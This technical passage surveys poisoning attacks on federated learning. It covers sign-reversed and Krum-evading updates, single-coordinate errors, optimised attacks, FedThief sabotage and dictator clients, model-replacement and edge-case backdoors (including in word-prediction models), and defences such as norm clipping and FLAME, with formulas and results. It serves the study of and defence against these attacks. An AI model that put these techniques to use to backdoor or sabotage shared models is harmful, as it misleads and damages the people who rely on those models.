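People often call any failed run "divergence", so the word covers several different outcomes. Suppose ten clients train the one-parameter model from the first section, whose best value is w = 2.2. Nine of them send the exact gradient g, the tenth is Byzantine, and the server takes a plain average with a step size of 0.1. Training starts at w = 1.

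| Tenth client sends | Average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| −19g | −g | Unbounded growth: the distance from 2.2 grows by 25% every round |
| 71g | 8g | Oscillation: w jumps between 1 and 3.4 |
| −9g | 0 | Stalling: w stays at 1 |
| g + 55 | g + 5.5 | Convergence to a poor model: w settles at 0 |

Unbounded growth soon produces numbers too large for the computer to store, so the server can easily notice it. Oscillation and stalling show up as a loss that stops falling too early. Convergence to a poor model is harder to recognise. If the last run in the table had started at w = −1, the loss would have fallen from 13.1 to 6.4 and levelled off, as in a healthy run. The server could not know that the best model has a loss of 0.325.

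A convergence theorem that promises only a small gradient rules out unbounded growth, but not convergence to a poor model.

### How long a reversed update should be

The simplest attacks on a plain average use very long vectors, because nothing limits how far one client can move the result. A more deliberate attacker reverses the sign, so that the update points exactly away from the honest gradient. If m − f honest clients send g and f attackers send −c·g, the average is

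((m − f − c·f)/m) · g

Suppose the m − f honest clients all send the same update, and the f attackers send that update reversed and multiplied by c. The average points the wrong way only if c is greater than (m − f)/f. With two attackers among ten clients, the reversed updates must be more than four times as long as the honest ones. Shorter reversed updates only slow training down.

Robust rules limit the effect of long vectors, but Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) showed in *Fall of Empires* that this limit does not guarantee a step in the right direction. Their example for the median has one parameter and five clients. Three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of the five values is −0.1, so the server moves the model the wrong way. Sending −4,000 instead of −4 would not change the result, because the median is the lowest honest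 value whenever both attackers send values below it.

The median stayed close to the honest mean in this example, with a squared error of 0.04, or 1.5 times the variance of the honest updates. With five clients and two attackers, no rule can keep this ratio below f/(m − 2f) = 2 in every case, so even a rule with the best possible κ could return a value like −0.1. Closeness to the honest mean guarantees descent only if the error is shorter than the gradient, because a longer error can reverse the gradient and one of equal length can cancel it. As training approaches an optimum, the gradient shrinks towards zero while the noise in the honest updates remains, so a reversal eventually becomes possible for any fixed κ above zero.

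Reversal becomes possible earlier when there are more attackers. If they make up just under half of the clients, they can make the median equal to the lowest honest value. Xie and colleagues use the fact that, with m clients and f attackers, the lowest of the m − f honest values is below their mean by at least their standard deviation divided by √(m − f − 1). For 13 honest clients, this minimum distance is 0.29 standard deviations, but if the honest values follow a bell curve, the typical distance is about 1.67. Twelve attackers among 25 clients can therefore usually reverse the update to any parameter whose gradient is smaller than that. With only five attackers among 25 clients, the median is the eighth-lowest of 20 honest values, and the typical distance falls to about 0.31 standard deviations.

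Krum has the opposite weakness. It can select a short reversed vector when the attackers all send the same one. In Xie and colleagues' example, six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with a mean of about 0.22, and three attackers all send −0.1. With m = 9 and f = 3, Krum scores each value by summing the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours. For an attacker, these are the two other copies of −0.1, at distance zero, and the honest values 0 and 0.02, so its score is 0.01 + 0.0144 = 0.0244. The lowest honest score is 0.0304, for the value 0, so Krum selects −0.1.

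Their theorem generalises this to vectors of any dimension for m = 2f + 3, the largest share of attackers that Krum allows. Every attacker sends −ε times the honest mean, where ε is a small positive number. An attacker's score then contains only two non-zero distances, however many clients there are, while an honest client's score contains m − f − 2 of them. With enough clients, an attacker must therefore have the lowest score, and Krum selects its update. The theorem assumes that honest updates are no further from their mean than the length of that mean, and that any two of them differ by at least ε times that length. It also requires more than 2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2 honest clients, or more than 884 when ε = 0.1. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as the example with six honest clients shows.

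Xie and colleagues do not dispute the earlier theorems. Their attack is consistent with the theorem for Krum, which guarantees a positive inner product only while the gradient is much larger than the noise. For 25 clients, 11 of them Byzantine, the formula in the previous section requires the gradient to be about 59 times as large as the noise.

Xie and colleagues tested these attacks on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients. After training had made some progress, they replaced 12 honest gradients per round with malicious ones when attacking the median, and 11 when attacking Krum. The table compares their results with what the formula above gives for a plain average with 12 attackers.

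| Attackers send | Plain average (calculated) | Median (tested) | Krum (tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mean, reversed, 10 times as long | −4.28 times the honest mean | Failed | Held |
| Honest mean, reversed, a tenth as long | 0.47 times the honest mean | Failed | Failed |
| Zero | 0.52 times the honest mean | Stalled | – |
| Honest mean, same direction, 10 times as long | 5.32 times the honest mean | Held | – |

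Short reversed vectors broke both robust rules, although they would only have halved the speed of plain averaging. An attacker could therefore have succeeded by sending short vectors without knowing which of the two robust rules the server used.

Earlier experiments missed these weaknesses because of the attacks they used. Blanchard and colleagues tested Krum against reversed vectors, but made them very long. When Yin and colleagues tested the median with false labels, the malicious gradients probably fell on both sides of the honest ones and largely cancelled out. But Xie and colleagues gave the attacker 44% to 48% of the clients, so their results don't show how well the attack works with 10% or 20%.

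### One large error among many small ones

Attackers can also exploit a model's large number of parameters. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi et al., 2018) pointed out that the distance between two vectors does not show whether they differ slightly in every entry or greatly in one.

Suppose a model has d parameters and each honest update has independent noise with standard deviation σ in every entry. Two honest updates are then about σ√(2d) apart. The attacker takes the honest mean, which is about σ√d from each honest update, and adds an error B to a single entry. The squared distance between this malicious update and an honest one is then about dσ² + B². If B is at most σ√d, the malicious update is no further from the honest ones than they are from each other. For a model with a million parameters, B can be 1,000 times the normal noise in that entry.

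Krum compares whole vectors, so it can select such an update. The update's total error is about as large as an honest update's, so a guarantee based on distance still holds. But the noise in honest updates changes direction from round to round and partly cancels, whereas the attacker can push the same parameter in the same direction every time. According to *Cronus* (2019), which proposes another defence for collaborative training, this moves the model into a poor region of the parameter space and destroys its accuracy.

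Because a neural network's loss is non-convex, the model may stay where the attack leaves it. In one of El Mhamdi and colleagues' MNIST tests, the attack lasted 50 epochs and the model did not recover in the next 950. The main tests are weak evidence for the paper's claim that one attacker is enough, because the attacker controlled nearly half of the clients and the damage depended on the learning rate.

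Measuring distance by the largest difference in any one parameter would catch a single large error, but it would let an attacker shift every parameter slightly. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead proposed Bulyan, which filters twice. The server first applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly to select m − 2f updates. Then, for each parameter, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the m − 4f values closest to it, as *FedGraM* (2025) describes. The second step removes a large error in one parameter because the error is far from that parameter's median.

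Bulyan's guarantee requires m to be at least 4f + 3. With 100 clients, it covers up to 24 attackers, compared with 48 for Krum. The server also has to run Krum many times per round. Because Bulyan's first step relies on Krum, Xie and colleagues suspected it might share Krum's weakness to short reversed vectors.

### Attacks computed for a known rule

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, turned the attacker's choice into an optimisation problem. For each parameter j, let s_j be +1 if the parameter would increase in this round without an attack, and −1 if it would decrease. Let w be the model that the server would compute without an attack, and w′ the one it computes with it. The attacker chooses its vectors to maximise

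Σ_j s_j·(w_j − w′_j)

This goal rewards every shift against the direction training was taking. The attack was much more effective against the median and trimmed mean with this goal than with the goal of moving the model as far as possible in any direction.

The solution depends on the rule. For the trimmed mean, the best attack is to send values beyond the lowest honest value of each parameter that would have risen, and beyond the highest of each that would have fallen. Fang and colleagues keep these values near the honest extremes so that they don't stand out, and use the same attack for the median. Against Krum, the attacker sends

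w_t − λ·s

where w_t is the current shared model and λ is a positive number. The update changes every parameter by the same amount in the wrong direction, instead of concentrating the error in one. The other attackers send almost identical vectors to improve its score. To find a large λ that still works, the attacker starts from a theoretical upper limit and halves it until Krum would select the malicious vector.

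All this assumes that the attacker knows the honest updates. An attacker with partial knowledge sees only the updates its own clients would have sent honestly, and uses their average to guess s. In a test with the trimmed mean and 100 clients, 20 of them compromised, it guessed 76% of the directions correctly. Against the median and trimmed mean, it also estimates the mean and standard deviation of each parameter from its own clients, and sends values three to four standard deviations from that mean.

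In the main experiments, the attacker controlled 20 of 100 clients and the data were moderately non-IID. The server was given the number of attackers and set f correctly. The table gives the share of MNIST test images that a neural network misclassified. In the random attack, the attacker draws values from a bell curve fitted to the normal updates.

| Rule | No attack | Random | False labels | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
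|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Median | 6% | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |

Krum was the least robust rule here, possibly because it uses a single update while the other two combine several. Harder images led to larger errors. On tissue images from cancer patients, the partial-knowledge attack raised the trimmed mean's error rate from 17% to 69%. The attacks on MNIST had a clear effect once the attacker controlled about 10% to 15% of the clients.

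Knowing the aggregation rule mattered, but some attacks also worked against rules they were not designed for. In tests with logistic regression, an attack designed for the trimmed mean had no effect on Krum but raised the median's error from 13% to 20%. An attack designed for Krum raised it to 18%.

These results are consistent with the error rates that Yin and colleagues proved for the median and trimmed mean. Those rates leave out constant factors, and Fang and colleagues point out that a constant can determine whether a model is useful. The proofs also assume IID data, and the data in these experiments was not IID.

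Fang and colleagues also compared their attack, which alters the updates directly, with an advanced form of data poisoning. Producing 240 poisoned examples from a reduced MNIST set of 6,000 took ten days on a graphics card. Spread over 20 compromised clients, these examples raised the error under plain averaging from 10% to 15%, while the direct attack with partial knowledge raised it to 54%. Under the median, the poisoned examples raised the error by only one percentage point.

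### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later work has tried to reduce the privileged knowledge attackers need. XFED (Mouri et al., 2026) doesn't even need the compromised clients to communicate. In *FedThief*, Zhang and Ye (2025) tested six aggregation rules against three existing attacks, chosen because the attacker needs to know neither the honest updates nor the server's rule. One of these, Min-Sum, keeps the total squared distance between the malicious update and the others below a limit, which makes a distance-based rule less likely to reject it.

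The tests used 50 clients with IID data and 40 rounds of training. The table gives the shared model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Min-Sum.

| Rule | No attack | 20% attackers | 40% attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average (FedAvg) | 61.3% | 54.9% | 38.8% |
| MultiKrum | 56.2% | 50.0% | 34.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 56.3% | 48.2% | 30.1% |
| Median | 55.3% | 47.9% | 29.2% |
| Bulyan | 59.4% | 53.0% | 22.2% |

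Plain averaging did better than every robust rule in the table, with and without an attack. Min-Sum's vectors have to stay near the honest ones, so averaging dilutes them, but a robust rule may discard honest updates and keep the malicious ones. Averaging still isn't safe, because an attacker who knew that the server used it could send one very long vector instead. Bulyan's guarantee covers at most 11 attackers among 50 clients, so its result at 40%, or 20 attackers, is little evidence about whether the guarantee holds.

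The task also made a large difference. On MNIST, accuracy stayed above 93% under Min-Sum for every rule, even when 40% of clients were attackers. A defence that looks strong on handwritten digits may therefore be much weaker on harder images.

### Whether anyone would notice

Monitoring the training error is not always enough to detect an attack. Fang and colleagues found that the training error kept falling until convergence while their attack was running, so a server that returned to an earlier model whenever the error jumped would never have done so. This partly answers the objection that an operator would soon notice the model getting worse and stop the attack. The objection does hold for unbounded growth, and anyone who tests a digit classifier with a 75% error rate will see that it has failed.

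They also let the server keep the model with the lowest test error from the whole run instead of the final model. When the attacker had partial knowledge, this reduced the median's error from 28% to 11%, but Krum's only from 75% to 69%. The operator also can't identify the cause of a poor result from the result alone, since client drift can produce one too and there is no unattacked run for comparison.

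An operator who suspects an attack still has to find out which clients are responsible. Fang and colleagues gave the server 100 validation examples. In each round, it computed the model with and without each client's update and removed the updates that raised the validation loss most. With the trimmed mean and logistic regression, this reduced the error under attack from 23% to 12%, the level without an attack. With Krum, the error fell only from 72% to 58%. The method also makes the model slower to learn from unusual new data, because honest updates based on such data can look harmful.

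### What a saboteur gains

Another objection is that the attacker gains nothing, since it has to train, communicate and risk exposure, only to end up with the same bad model as everyone else. A faulty machine needs no motive, but the attacks in this section require careful calculation. Fang and colleagues suggest that a company might attack a competitor's system, in which case it would not need the model.

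Zhang and Ye consider competitors who train a model together, as banks or hospitals might. Their method, FedThief, is meant to give the attackers a better model than the one they spoil. Each malicious client keeps three models:

- a malicious model that follows the shared one and is the basis for the false updates;
- a private model that the attackers train honestly among themselves;
- an error model that the client updates with its own false gradients, to track the damage they do.

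A small classifier learns from held-out local data how to combine the three models' predictions. The private model then trains partly on these combined predictions, so it can still learn from the honest clients' contributions to the shared model.

When 40% of clients used the Min-Sum attack against plain averaging, the attackers' combined model reached 56.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the shared model reached 38.8%. Without an attack, everyone would have had 61.3%. The attackers therefore gave up 5.3 points to lower their competitors' accuracy by 22.4. This is worthwhile only if they value each point a competitor loses at more than about a quarter of a point of their own. With 20% attackers, they lose 3.7 points and their competitors lose 6.4, so the threshold rises to about 0.6. On MNIST, the attackers sometimes ended up with a slightly worse model than their victims.

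Part of the advantage comes from cooperation among the attackers. Using only their private model, without the two models that draw on the attack, they still reached 50.2% in the test with 40% attackers. This cooperation would require 20 of the 50 participants to trust one another while deceiving the other 30. Zhang and Ye also found that honest clients often ended up with a worse model than they could have trained alone. Those clients would have good reason to leave, ending the arrangement the attackers were exploiting. The experiments show that sabotage can give attackers a relative advantage, but they are simulations with IID data, so we cannot infer from them how often real partners would find it worthwhile.

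A client may also want to impose its own data on everyone else. Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri (2025), in *Power to the Clients*, call this a dictator client. It privately computes the models v_1, v_2 and so on that it would have obtained by training alone. In their setting, the server adds up the clients' gradients, and the dictator's message in round t simplifies to

(w_t − v_{t+1})/η

When the server takes its step, this message moves the shared model to v_{t+1}. The other clients' gradients from the same round shift it slightly away from that point, but the dictator cancels the shift in the next round, so only the last round's honest contributions remain in the final model.

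The attack assumes that every client takes part in every round and sends a single gradient, and that the server does not use a robust rule. The dictator needs to know only the learning rate, which it can estimate after one round. It could have trained almost the same model alone, but the attack gets the other clients to use it. In Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri's experimental setting, five clients each hold images from only two of ten classes, so a model trained on one client's data has no examples of the other eight. This would look like sabotage to the other four clients, although the model may work as intended on the dictator's own data.

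## Attacks that aim at chosen misclassifications

A targeted attack has to change the chosen predictions and leave the others intact, because a spoiled model is of little use to an attacker who wants other people to rely on it. Under plain averaging, a single client can do this by scaling up its update. Limiting the norm of updates weakens the attack, but how much depends on how often attackers take part and how rarely honest clients come across the chosen inputs.

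### Two objectives at once

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, write the attacker's goal as a sum of two losses. Let D be a set of ordinary examples with correct labels y, and B a set of chosen inputs with the attacker's labels τ. The attacker looks for parameters w that minimise

Σ_{(x, y) in D} ℓ(w; x, y) + Σ_{(x, τ) in B} ℓ(w; x, τ)

where ℓ is the loss on one example. Main-task accuracy measures success on ordinary inputs, and backdoor accuracy is the share of chosen inputs that get the attacker's label.

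The one-parameter model from the first section can't meet both objectives, because it predicts wx, and any change to w alters the prediction for every x other than zero. With a second parameter v, the model can predict wx + vz, where z is 1 if the input has some unusual feature and 0 otherwise. If w = 2.2 and v = 0, it predicts 2.2 for x = 1, with or without the feature. If the attacker sets v to 10, the prediction for x = 1 is still 2.2 without the feature but becomes 12.2 with it. Tests on ordinary inputs would show no difference, because v has no effect when z = 0.

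Large neural networks can learn a good deal beyond their main task, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute part of the success of backdoors to this extra capacity.

### One input, a natural feature or an added pattern

The narrowest targeted attacks aim to misclassify a single input. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) tried to make a clothing-image classifier label one particular picture of a sandal as a sneaker.

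A semantic backdoor makes the model produce the attacker's chosen output for all inputs that share a natural feature. For example, the model may label green cars as birds, or a keyboard app may suggest "delicious" whenever someone types "pasta from Astoria is". The attacker doesn't have to alter these inputs, so an ordinary user can trigger the backdoor without knowing it exists. Bagdasaryan and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants cars to classify a certain advertisement as a stop sign. Without a backdoor, the attacker would have to tamper with hundreds of billboards.

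In a pixel-pattern backdoor, the trigger is a mark the attacker adds to an image, such as a small square in the corner. The same mark works on any image, but the attacker must be able to alter the image when the model is in use. Bagdasaryan and colleagues consider this the weaker kind of attack, because someone who can alter an image can often fool an unmodified model too.

Some triggers have the advantages of both kinds. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) used sunglasses to make a model misjudge a person's hair colour. Sunglasses occur naturally in photographs, and an attacker can also put on a pair.

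### Why false examples alone fade

The obvious way to create a backdoor is to train on falsely labelled trigger examples mixed with ordinary ones and return the result like any other client, but averaging weakens the effect. Suppose a round has ten clients with equal amounts of data. One trains its copy of the two-parameter model until v = 10, while the others stay at v = 0. The average is v = 1, so the averaged model predicts 3.2 on trigger inputs instead of the 12.2 that the attacker's copy predicts. With 100 clients, v would be only 0.1. A classifier's answer doesn't change unless the shift is large enough to make another class score highest.

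The attacker can try to add to this shift in later rounds, but honest training may undo it between those rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a backdoor introduced in this way quickly faded from the shared model, so the attacker had to take part often and still made slow progress. Bhagoji and colleagues added 1,000 copies of the sandal image, labelled as a sneaker, to one client's training data. With ten clients in every round, this had no effect on how the shared model classified the image.

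### Model replacement

An attacker who can alter its update can compensate for the averaging. Let w* be a model that the attacker has trained to meet both objectives, starting from w_t. If client a sends the update Δ_a, FedAvg gives

w_{t+1} = w_t + (n_a/n_S)·Δ_a + Σ_{k≠a} (n_k/n_S)·Δ_k

An attacker who knew the honest updates could make this equal w* exactly, as with any linear rule. Model replacement does without that knowledge. Near convergence, the honest clients' differences point in various directions and nearly cancel, so the last sum is close to zero. The attacker ignores it and sends

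Δ_a = (n_S/n_a)·(w* − w_t)

The server multiplies this by n_a/n_S, and the new model is w* plus the small remaining contribution of the honest clients. If all m clients have equal amounts of data, the scaling factor is m. In the two-parameter example with ten clients, the attacker sends a change of 100 in v, so the average becomes 10.

The factor by which the attacker has to scale its difference depends on the server's step size, η_s. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a version of FedAvg in which the server adds up the m differences and multiplies the sum by η_s/K, so the attacker has to scale by K/η_s. Their image experiment had K = 100 and η_s = 1, which gives a factor of 100, even though only ten clients took part in each round. The factor is ten times the number of participating clients because the server moved the model only a tenth of the way towards the average of the local models, and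 the attacker had to make up for this as well.

The attacker may not know these numbers, but it can start with a small factor and increase it each round while measuring backdoor accuracy on the models it receives. The factor doesn't have to be exact. In a word-prediction test where full replacement required a factor of 100, smaller factors also gave high backdoor accuracy, and much larger ones did not ruin main-task accuracy.

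### What a single client achieved

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten per round, and moderately non-IID data. They used three semantic backdoors: green cars, cars with racing stripes and cars in front of a vertically striped wall. The attacker wanted the model to label all of them as birds. When the server selected one malicious client in one round, backdoor accuracy immediately rose to nearly 100% and then gradually declined, while main-task accuracy did not change. Data poisoning alone did not introduce the backdoor in a single round.

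The test of backdoor accuracy was narrow. For each feature, Bagdasaryan and colleagues held back three photographs and tested the model on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of them. They also arranged the data so that only the attacker had training images with that feature.

In a second set of experiments, the attacker controlled a fixed share of the clients for 100 rounds. On CIFAR-10, replacement with 1% of clients achieved the same high average backdoor accuracy as data poisoning with 20%. In the word-prediction task, the eight malicious clients made up 0.01% of the total. With 100 clients per round, the server would draw one of them about once in 100 rounds, so their average backdoor accuracy of 50% depends on the backdoor lasting through rounds that include none of them.

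Bagdasaryan and colleagues give two figures for the number of malicious clients that data poisoning needs in the same task. The figure in their introduction is the 400 clients quoted earlier (0.5% of the total), but the figure in their results section is 2.5%, or about 2,000 clients. Data poisoning therefore needed either 50 or 250 times as many malicious clients as replacement. Replacement was far more efficient by either figure, but how much more is uncertain.

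One client can also introduce several backdoors at once. In a single round, Bagdasaryan and colleagues inserted ten, each pairing a trigger sentence with a different ending. Backdoor accuracy reached at least 90% for all ten, and main-task accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The update vector had a larger norm than for a single backdoor.

Bhagoji and colleagues tested a more limited attack on IID data. Ten clients took part in every round, and one was malicious. It trained on the sandal image, falsely labeled as a sneaker, and multiplied the resulting update by ten. The shared model's confidence in the false label was 0.63 in the second round, 0.93 in the third and 0.99 in the fourth. The model still became accurate on other images. When the attacker also estimated the honest clients' combined update from the previous round, confidence in the second round was 0.82.

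This shows that an attack can work before the model has converged, when replacement is less reliable. But the attack changed only one image, and the attacker took part in every round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that such an attacker must keep taking part to maintain the backdoor, because boosted training makes the model forget faster.

Robust aggregation rules did not reliably stop either attack. Krum uses a single client's update unchanged, so if it selects a malicious client, no other updates dilute the attack. In Bhagoji and colleagues' test, Krum selected the malicious client in 26 of 40 rounds. Under the coordinate-wise median, the shared model gave the false label with a confidence of about 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds, even though the attacker had not scaled its update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues accept that the median protects against replacement, but it reduced their word-prediction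 model's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% even without an attack.

### Why backdoors fade or last

After the attacker's round, honest clients continue to train the shared model, and their updates can overwrite the backdoor. This is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a new task loses an earlier one it is no longer trained on.

In the two-parameter example, the speed of forgetting depends on the share of honest examples that have the trigger. Suppose a share ρ of honest examples has z = 1 and correct labels, and w is fixed at a value that fits them exactly. The gradient with respect to v is v for each of these examples and zero for all others. The average gradient is therefore ρ·v, and with a step size of 0.1, each round of FedSGD reduces v by a fraction 0.1ρ.

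| Share of honest examples with the trigger | Loss of v per round | Rounds until v has halved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 69 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 693 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | about 6,900 |
| None | 0 | never |

In a real network, the parameters that carry the backdoor also serve other purposes, so honest updates can disturb it even if no honest client has a trigger example. The experiments still show a similar pattern. The striped-wall backdoor outlasted the green-car backdoor, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect this is because green cars are more similar to the honest clients' images. Word-prediction backdoors with a common trigger such as "like driving" faded faster than those with unusual triggers, though even one of the weaker ones lasted more than 20 rounds.

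The structure of the word-prediction model helps explain this. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word, made up 94% of its parameters, and a client changes only the embeddings of words in its own data. Few updates therefore change the embeddings of trigger words that hardly anyone uses.

A backdoor also tends to last longer if it is introduced later in training. Early on, all clients are learning the same patterns, so their combined update is large and overwrites the backdoor. Later, their updates reflect what is peculiar to each client and mostly cancel. In a run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors from the first rounds soon disappeared, while those introduced after round 1,000 tended to last. A client can't choose its round, but once the early rounds are over, conditions favour the attacker for as long as training continues.

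An attacker can also train the model so that the backdoor lasts. Bagdasaryan and colleagues lowered the malicious client's learning rate to keep w* close to the current model. As a side effect, backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped after the attack and then rose again. They think honest updates first moved the model out of a small region that contained the backdoor and later brought it back into such a region. According to *FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a later attack called Neurotoxin puts the backdoor in parameters that honest clients hardly use.

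### Norm clipping

Model replacement requires a long update, which the server can shorten. With norm clipping and equally weighted clients, the server computes

w_{t+1} = w_t + (1/m) · Σ_k Δ_k / max(1, ‖Δ_k‖/M)

where M is the greatest length it allows. Updates no longer than M stay as they are, and the server scales longer ones down to length M. An attacker can therefore move the model by at most M/m in a round, whatever it sends.

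Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, argued that this simple defence is enough against known attacks. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, treated each person as one client, and drew 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain writers' 7s as 1s. Unlike Bagdasaryan and colleagues, they let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of these 7s.

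In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. One attacker took part in every round, equivalent to 3.3% of all clients being attackers, and knew M. With M = 3, the backdoor failed and main-task accuracy hardly changed. With M = 5, clipping alone did not stop the attack, but adding a little random noise to the model afterward helped. This combination is called weak differential privacy because differential privacy uses the same two steps, with more noise, to hide what any one client contributed. The noise here was too small for a meaningful privacy guarantee.

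Even without a defence, the attack became less effective when the attacker controlled less than 1% of clients. Sun and colleagues consider ten million clients realistic for a system on phones, of which 1% would be 100,000 phones. Backdoors that covered more writers were also harder to introduce, partly because honest clients then had more examples to correct the model with.

The two-parameter example shows why these conditions matter. With M = 3 and m = 30, one attacker can raise v by at most 0.1 per round. Suppose honest training removes a fraction λ of v in each round. If the attacker takes part in one round out of r, v levels off at roughly

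v ≈ M/(m·r·λ)

With an attacker in every round and λ = 1%, v reaches 10, which is enough for the full backdoor. If the attacker takes part only once in ten rounds, v stays near 1 and the backdoor is weak. But if the trigger is so rare that λ is only 0.1%, the same attacker can still bring v to 10, although this takes thousands of rounds. Clipping stops a sudden replacement of the model in either case, but it doesn't stop the gradual attack if honest clients' updates erase the backdoor more slowly than the attacker builds it.

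Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already tested clipping and noise on their word-prediction model and were less optimistic. With 1,000 clients in a round, 50 of them malicious, the attack still worked for some trigger sentences. For five of the ten sentences, the backdoored model exceeded the clipping bound of 15. Settings strict enough to stop the attack completely also greatly reduced main-task accuracy.

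*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) extended Sun and colleagues' tests to text. In these tests, norm clipping reduced the risk from backdoors but did not come close to removing it. On Reddit comments, backdoor accuracy with clipping was about 62%, 60% and 70% for three backdoors, and adding noise reduced the first two to 57% and 55%. On Sentiment140, a collection of tweets labelled as positive or negative, backdoor accuracy was 43% with clipping and 35% when noise was added.

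### Backdoors on rare inputs

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) answered Sun and colleagues by choosing inputs that honest clients almost never have, which they call edge cases. A person may easily recognise an edge case, but because such inputs are rare in the training data, honest updates are unlikely to correct the false label.

They ran five tasks, each with an unusual group of inputs:

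| Task | Clients in total | Clients per round | Chosen inputs | Attacker's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 200 | 10 | Southwest Airlines planes | Truck |
| Handwritten digits | 3,383 | 30 | 7s from old Swedish church records | 1 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | 10 | People in certain ethnic dress | An unrelated label |
| Tweets | 1,948 | 10 | Praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | Negative |
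| Reddit word prediction | 80,000 | 100 | Sentences about Athens | A negative word |

Wang and colleagues report that attackers could introduce these backdoors with 0.5% to 1% of all clients. Plain data poisoning was sometimes enough, contrary to the earlier results. In the main tests of defences, one attacker took part every ten rounds. Norm clipping and the geometric median failed to block poisoned data, but Krum blocked it, and MultiKrum blocked it on photographs. An attacker that also controlled the length of its update and tuned the attack carefully got past all the defences they tested.

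These results are consistent with those of Sun and colleagues, whose honest clients had correctly labelled examples of the targeted digits. When Wang and colleagues gave honest clients some of the edge cases with correct labels, their attack weakened in all five tasks. It remained fairly strong when honest clients held half of the edge-case examples, so a few honest clients with such images may not be enough to stop it.

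A rarer trigger also allows a shorter update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that making "delicious" follow "pasta from Astoria is" required an update of length 53, which fell to 27 when they replaced "is" with the much rarer word "tastes". *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) describes an attack that changes only the embeddings of rare words. Clipping slowed this attack, but backdoor accuracy ended up nearly as high as without the defence, with the clipping bound set as low as possible without harming the main task.

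Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect such backdoors. For each example, the neurons in a given layer produce a list of values. If these lists are linearly independent across all ordinary and chosen examples, the attacker can change the layer's weights so that the chosen inputs get new outputs and the ordinary examples keep theirs exactly. Changing v does this in the two-parameter example. The required change is small if small alterations to the inputs would already make the network misclassify them, and it is larger when the lists for ordinary and chosen examples are similar.

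The condition is strict because the layer needs at least as many neurons as there are examples, which means at least 50,000 for the CIFAR-10 training images. But an attacker can tolerate a few changed predictions on ordinary inputs, so a backdoor doesn't need a network that meets the condition. Wang and colleagues also prove that checking a network for every possible backdoor is computationally intractable in the worst case, though some actual backdoors may still be easy to find.

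A defence against edge-case attacks can also harm honest clients with unusual data. When Wang and colleagues gave correctly labelled Southwest photographs to ten honest clients, Krum never selected those clients, and MultiKrum selected them only when several appeared in the same round. Random noise could stop the attack, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary images and even more on Southwest planes.

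An edge-case backdoor affects few predictions because it targets rare inputs. Its harm may still fall mainly on one small group, such as people who wear a particular kind of dress, and average accuracy would hardly change.

### Attacks and defences in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use norm clipping as a standard test for new attacks. *DOPA* (2025) describes an attack by a single client and tests it against defences that include clipping at two strengths, weak noise and FLAME. FLAME groups updates by direction, discards those outside the main group, clips the rest to their median length and adds noise.

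Other recent defences also try to identify malicious updates before averaging. An attacker who knows what the server measures can respond by adding a penalty for unusual updates to its own training objective, though this weakens the backdoor. Hu and colleagues therefore argue against fixed detection settings, which may reject honest clients with unusual data if they are too sensitive or miss a cautious attacker if they are too tolerant. Their method, FAROS, adjusts its sensitivity in each round according to how widely the updates are spread. They report that it does better than existing defences, but it assumes that most clients in every round are honest.

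Many of these tests may be too easy for the defence. Herath and colleagues point out that researchers usually test with artificial corner patches, which look unlike anything in the honest data and so are easier to separate from it. Their natural triggers, such as the sunglasses, worked under FedAvg, the trimmed mean, MultiKrum, FLAME and a newer filter. Herath and colleagues assumed that 10% to 20% of clients were malicious and working together, a much larger share than in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

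Fenaux and colleagues offer a theory of why single defences keep failing. They describe an attack by δ, the distance between the average update expected from honest clients and the average expected from malicious ones. Robust rules and outlier filters work best when δ is large, because malicious updates then stand out or exceed a limit. Removal works best when δ is small. In removal, the server repairs the model after aggregation, for instance by training it further on a small set of clean examples.

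Suppose a filter stops every attack with distance δ above δ_1, and removal erases every backdoor with δ below δ_2. An attacker can defeat both by choosing δ between δ_2 and δ_1, but only if δ_2 is smaller than δ_1. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that δ_2 is at least as large as δ_1 for some pair of defences. Their argument for the two thresholds is informal, so the conjecture rests on experiments.

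The experiments used CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, up to eight of them malicious, and the attacker could see the honest updates and the server's rule. To remove the attack's effect, the server trained the aggregated model on 2,000 clean images, with a limit on the size of each gradient. The table shows how many malicious clients the attacker needed to break each defence, first without this extra training and then with it. Multi-Metrics keeps the 30% of updates that look most typical on several distance measures. Median of means averages the updates within random groups, then takes the coordinate-wise median of those averages.

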